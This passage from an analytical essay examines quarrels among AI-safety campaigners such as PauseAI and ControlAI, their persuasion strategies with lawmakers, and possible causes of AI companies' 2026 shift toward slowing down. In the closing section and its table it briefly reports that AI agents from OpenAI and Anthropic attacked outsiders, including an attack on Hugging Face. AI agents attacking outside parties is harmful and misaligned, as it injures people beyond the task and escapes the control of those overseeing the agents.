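2. Work on joint projects with people from other camps.
3. Test disputed claims with evidence where possible.
4. Say so publicly when the other side is right.
5. Create democratic ways to oversee AI.

Elmore's farewell fits the warning closely because it treats a varied movement as one hostile bloc. Bensinger made a milder version of the same mistake when he lumped Open Philanthropy's researchers together with Anthropic's leaders. But the two sides are much less clearly divided in their opinions than in their friendships. Forum users who were surveyed held a range of positions, and both camps worked for SB 1047. The feud has not produced deadlock either. The companies and Governor Newsom defeated that bill without help from either camp.

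Some evidence supports the second remedy. PauseAI organized the London march with groups concerned about AI's present harms. PauseAI says that at the meeting afterward, people who had come because of those harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. PauseAI has an interest in saying so, but the joint march was larger than the San Francisco protest.

Bristow and colleagues offer little direct evidence that quarrels among AI researchers have harmed policy. They rely on comparisons with climate change and Covid, and they withhold some references to protect the people involved, so readers cannot check every example. Elmore could also reject their premise. She thinks friendship with the companies has disarmed the safety movement, and a campaign of stigma works only if some people lose friends. By that reasoning, breaking off relations is a way to avoid capture by the companies. This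 is a better defense of shunning company employees than of shunning effective altruists in general, because many effective altruists already want what she wants.

### Who persuades

Bristow and colleagues call a person who unexpectedly agrees with the other side a "surprising validator". Jacob Coxon is the most striking example in this dispute. His resignation posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. The San Francisco protest six months earlier drew at most a few hundred people.

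The comparison exaggerates Coxon's advantage. A view may mean only that someone scrolled past, while a protester gives up a Saturday. He also wrote when the public was already alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the gap is so large that the choice of messenger probably explains part of it. Listeners expect a campaigner to call AI companies reckless, but they pay more attention when an engineer who helped build the models says it and gives up his shares.

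Campaigners have a strong interest in how company employees see them. The stigma Elmore places on employees might push more of them to leave, or it might make them stop listening. Coxon's case is not evidence for either, because he attributed his decision to the companies' behavior. Elmore has at least offered to help people leave the companies.

Campaigners also disagree with each other about how to persuade politicians. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), ControlAI's leaders again treat ignorance as the main obstacle and say that one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker over. The group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). PauseAI thinks that a convinced politician will still do nothing unless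 voters demand action. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its organizers in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

An assessment by lgonza and a co-author, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, has some encouraging findings for each group. They belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and disclose this conflict of interest. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI's subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these accounted for only about 5 to 10 of the signatures. Briefings by roughly three staff members produced most of them.

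Collecting signatures does not pass a law, however. lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. One of them, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, got about 200,000 people to write to their representatives and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Briefings seem to be a cheap way to find sympathetic politicians, but PauseAI may be right that passing a law takes many more voters. If so, the two groups need each other's work, and donors gain little by treating them as rivals.

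### Credit for the companies' change of tone

ControlAI can trace some of its influence. Alex Sobel, a British MP who supports the group, used its input when he drafted an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI models in an emergency. Miotti and colleagues also credit one employee in Canada with briefing 89 lawmakers and prompting several parliamentary hearings. The claim is plausible because several ControlAI staff testified at those hearings, although it appears in a fundraising appeal.

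No such evidence connects the disputes to the AI companies, whose leaders began to speak much more favorably about slowing down in 2026. Four explanations for this change are plausible, but the evidence needed to confirm any of them is not yet public.

| Possible cause | What fits | What its supporters would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Pause campaigns | They asked for a halt three years before the companies' leaders spoke this way | Messages or drafts in which executives respond to the campaigns |
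| Governance groups and evaluators | Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators | That he took the idea from their proposals, and that it made him more willing to slow down |
| Employees | Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned | That he wrote or changed it because of staff pressure |
| Accidents | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after their agents attacked outsiders | That the leaders would not have changed their tone without the accidents |

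Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause. The attack on Hugging Face, the employees' open letter and Coxon's resignation all came later, so none of them can have started the change, though any of them may have hastened it. By June, campaigners and governance groups had both been at work for years and could each claim some of the credit. But the models had also become much more capable, and executives who had feared powerful AI since the 2010s may have grown more worried without prompting from either side.
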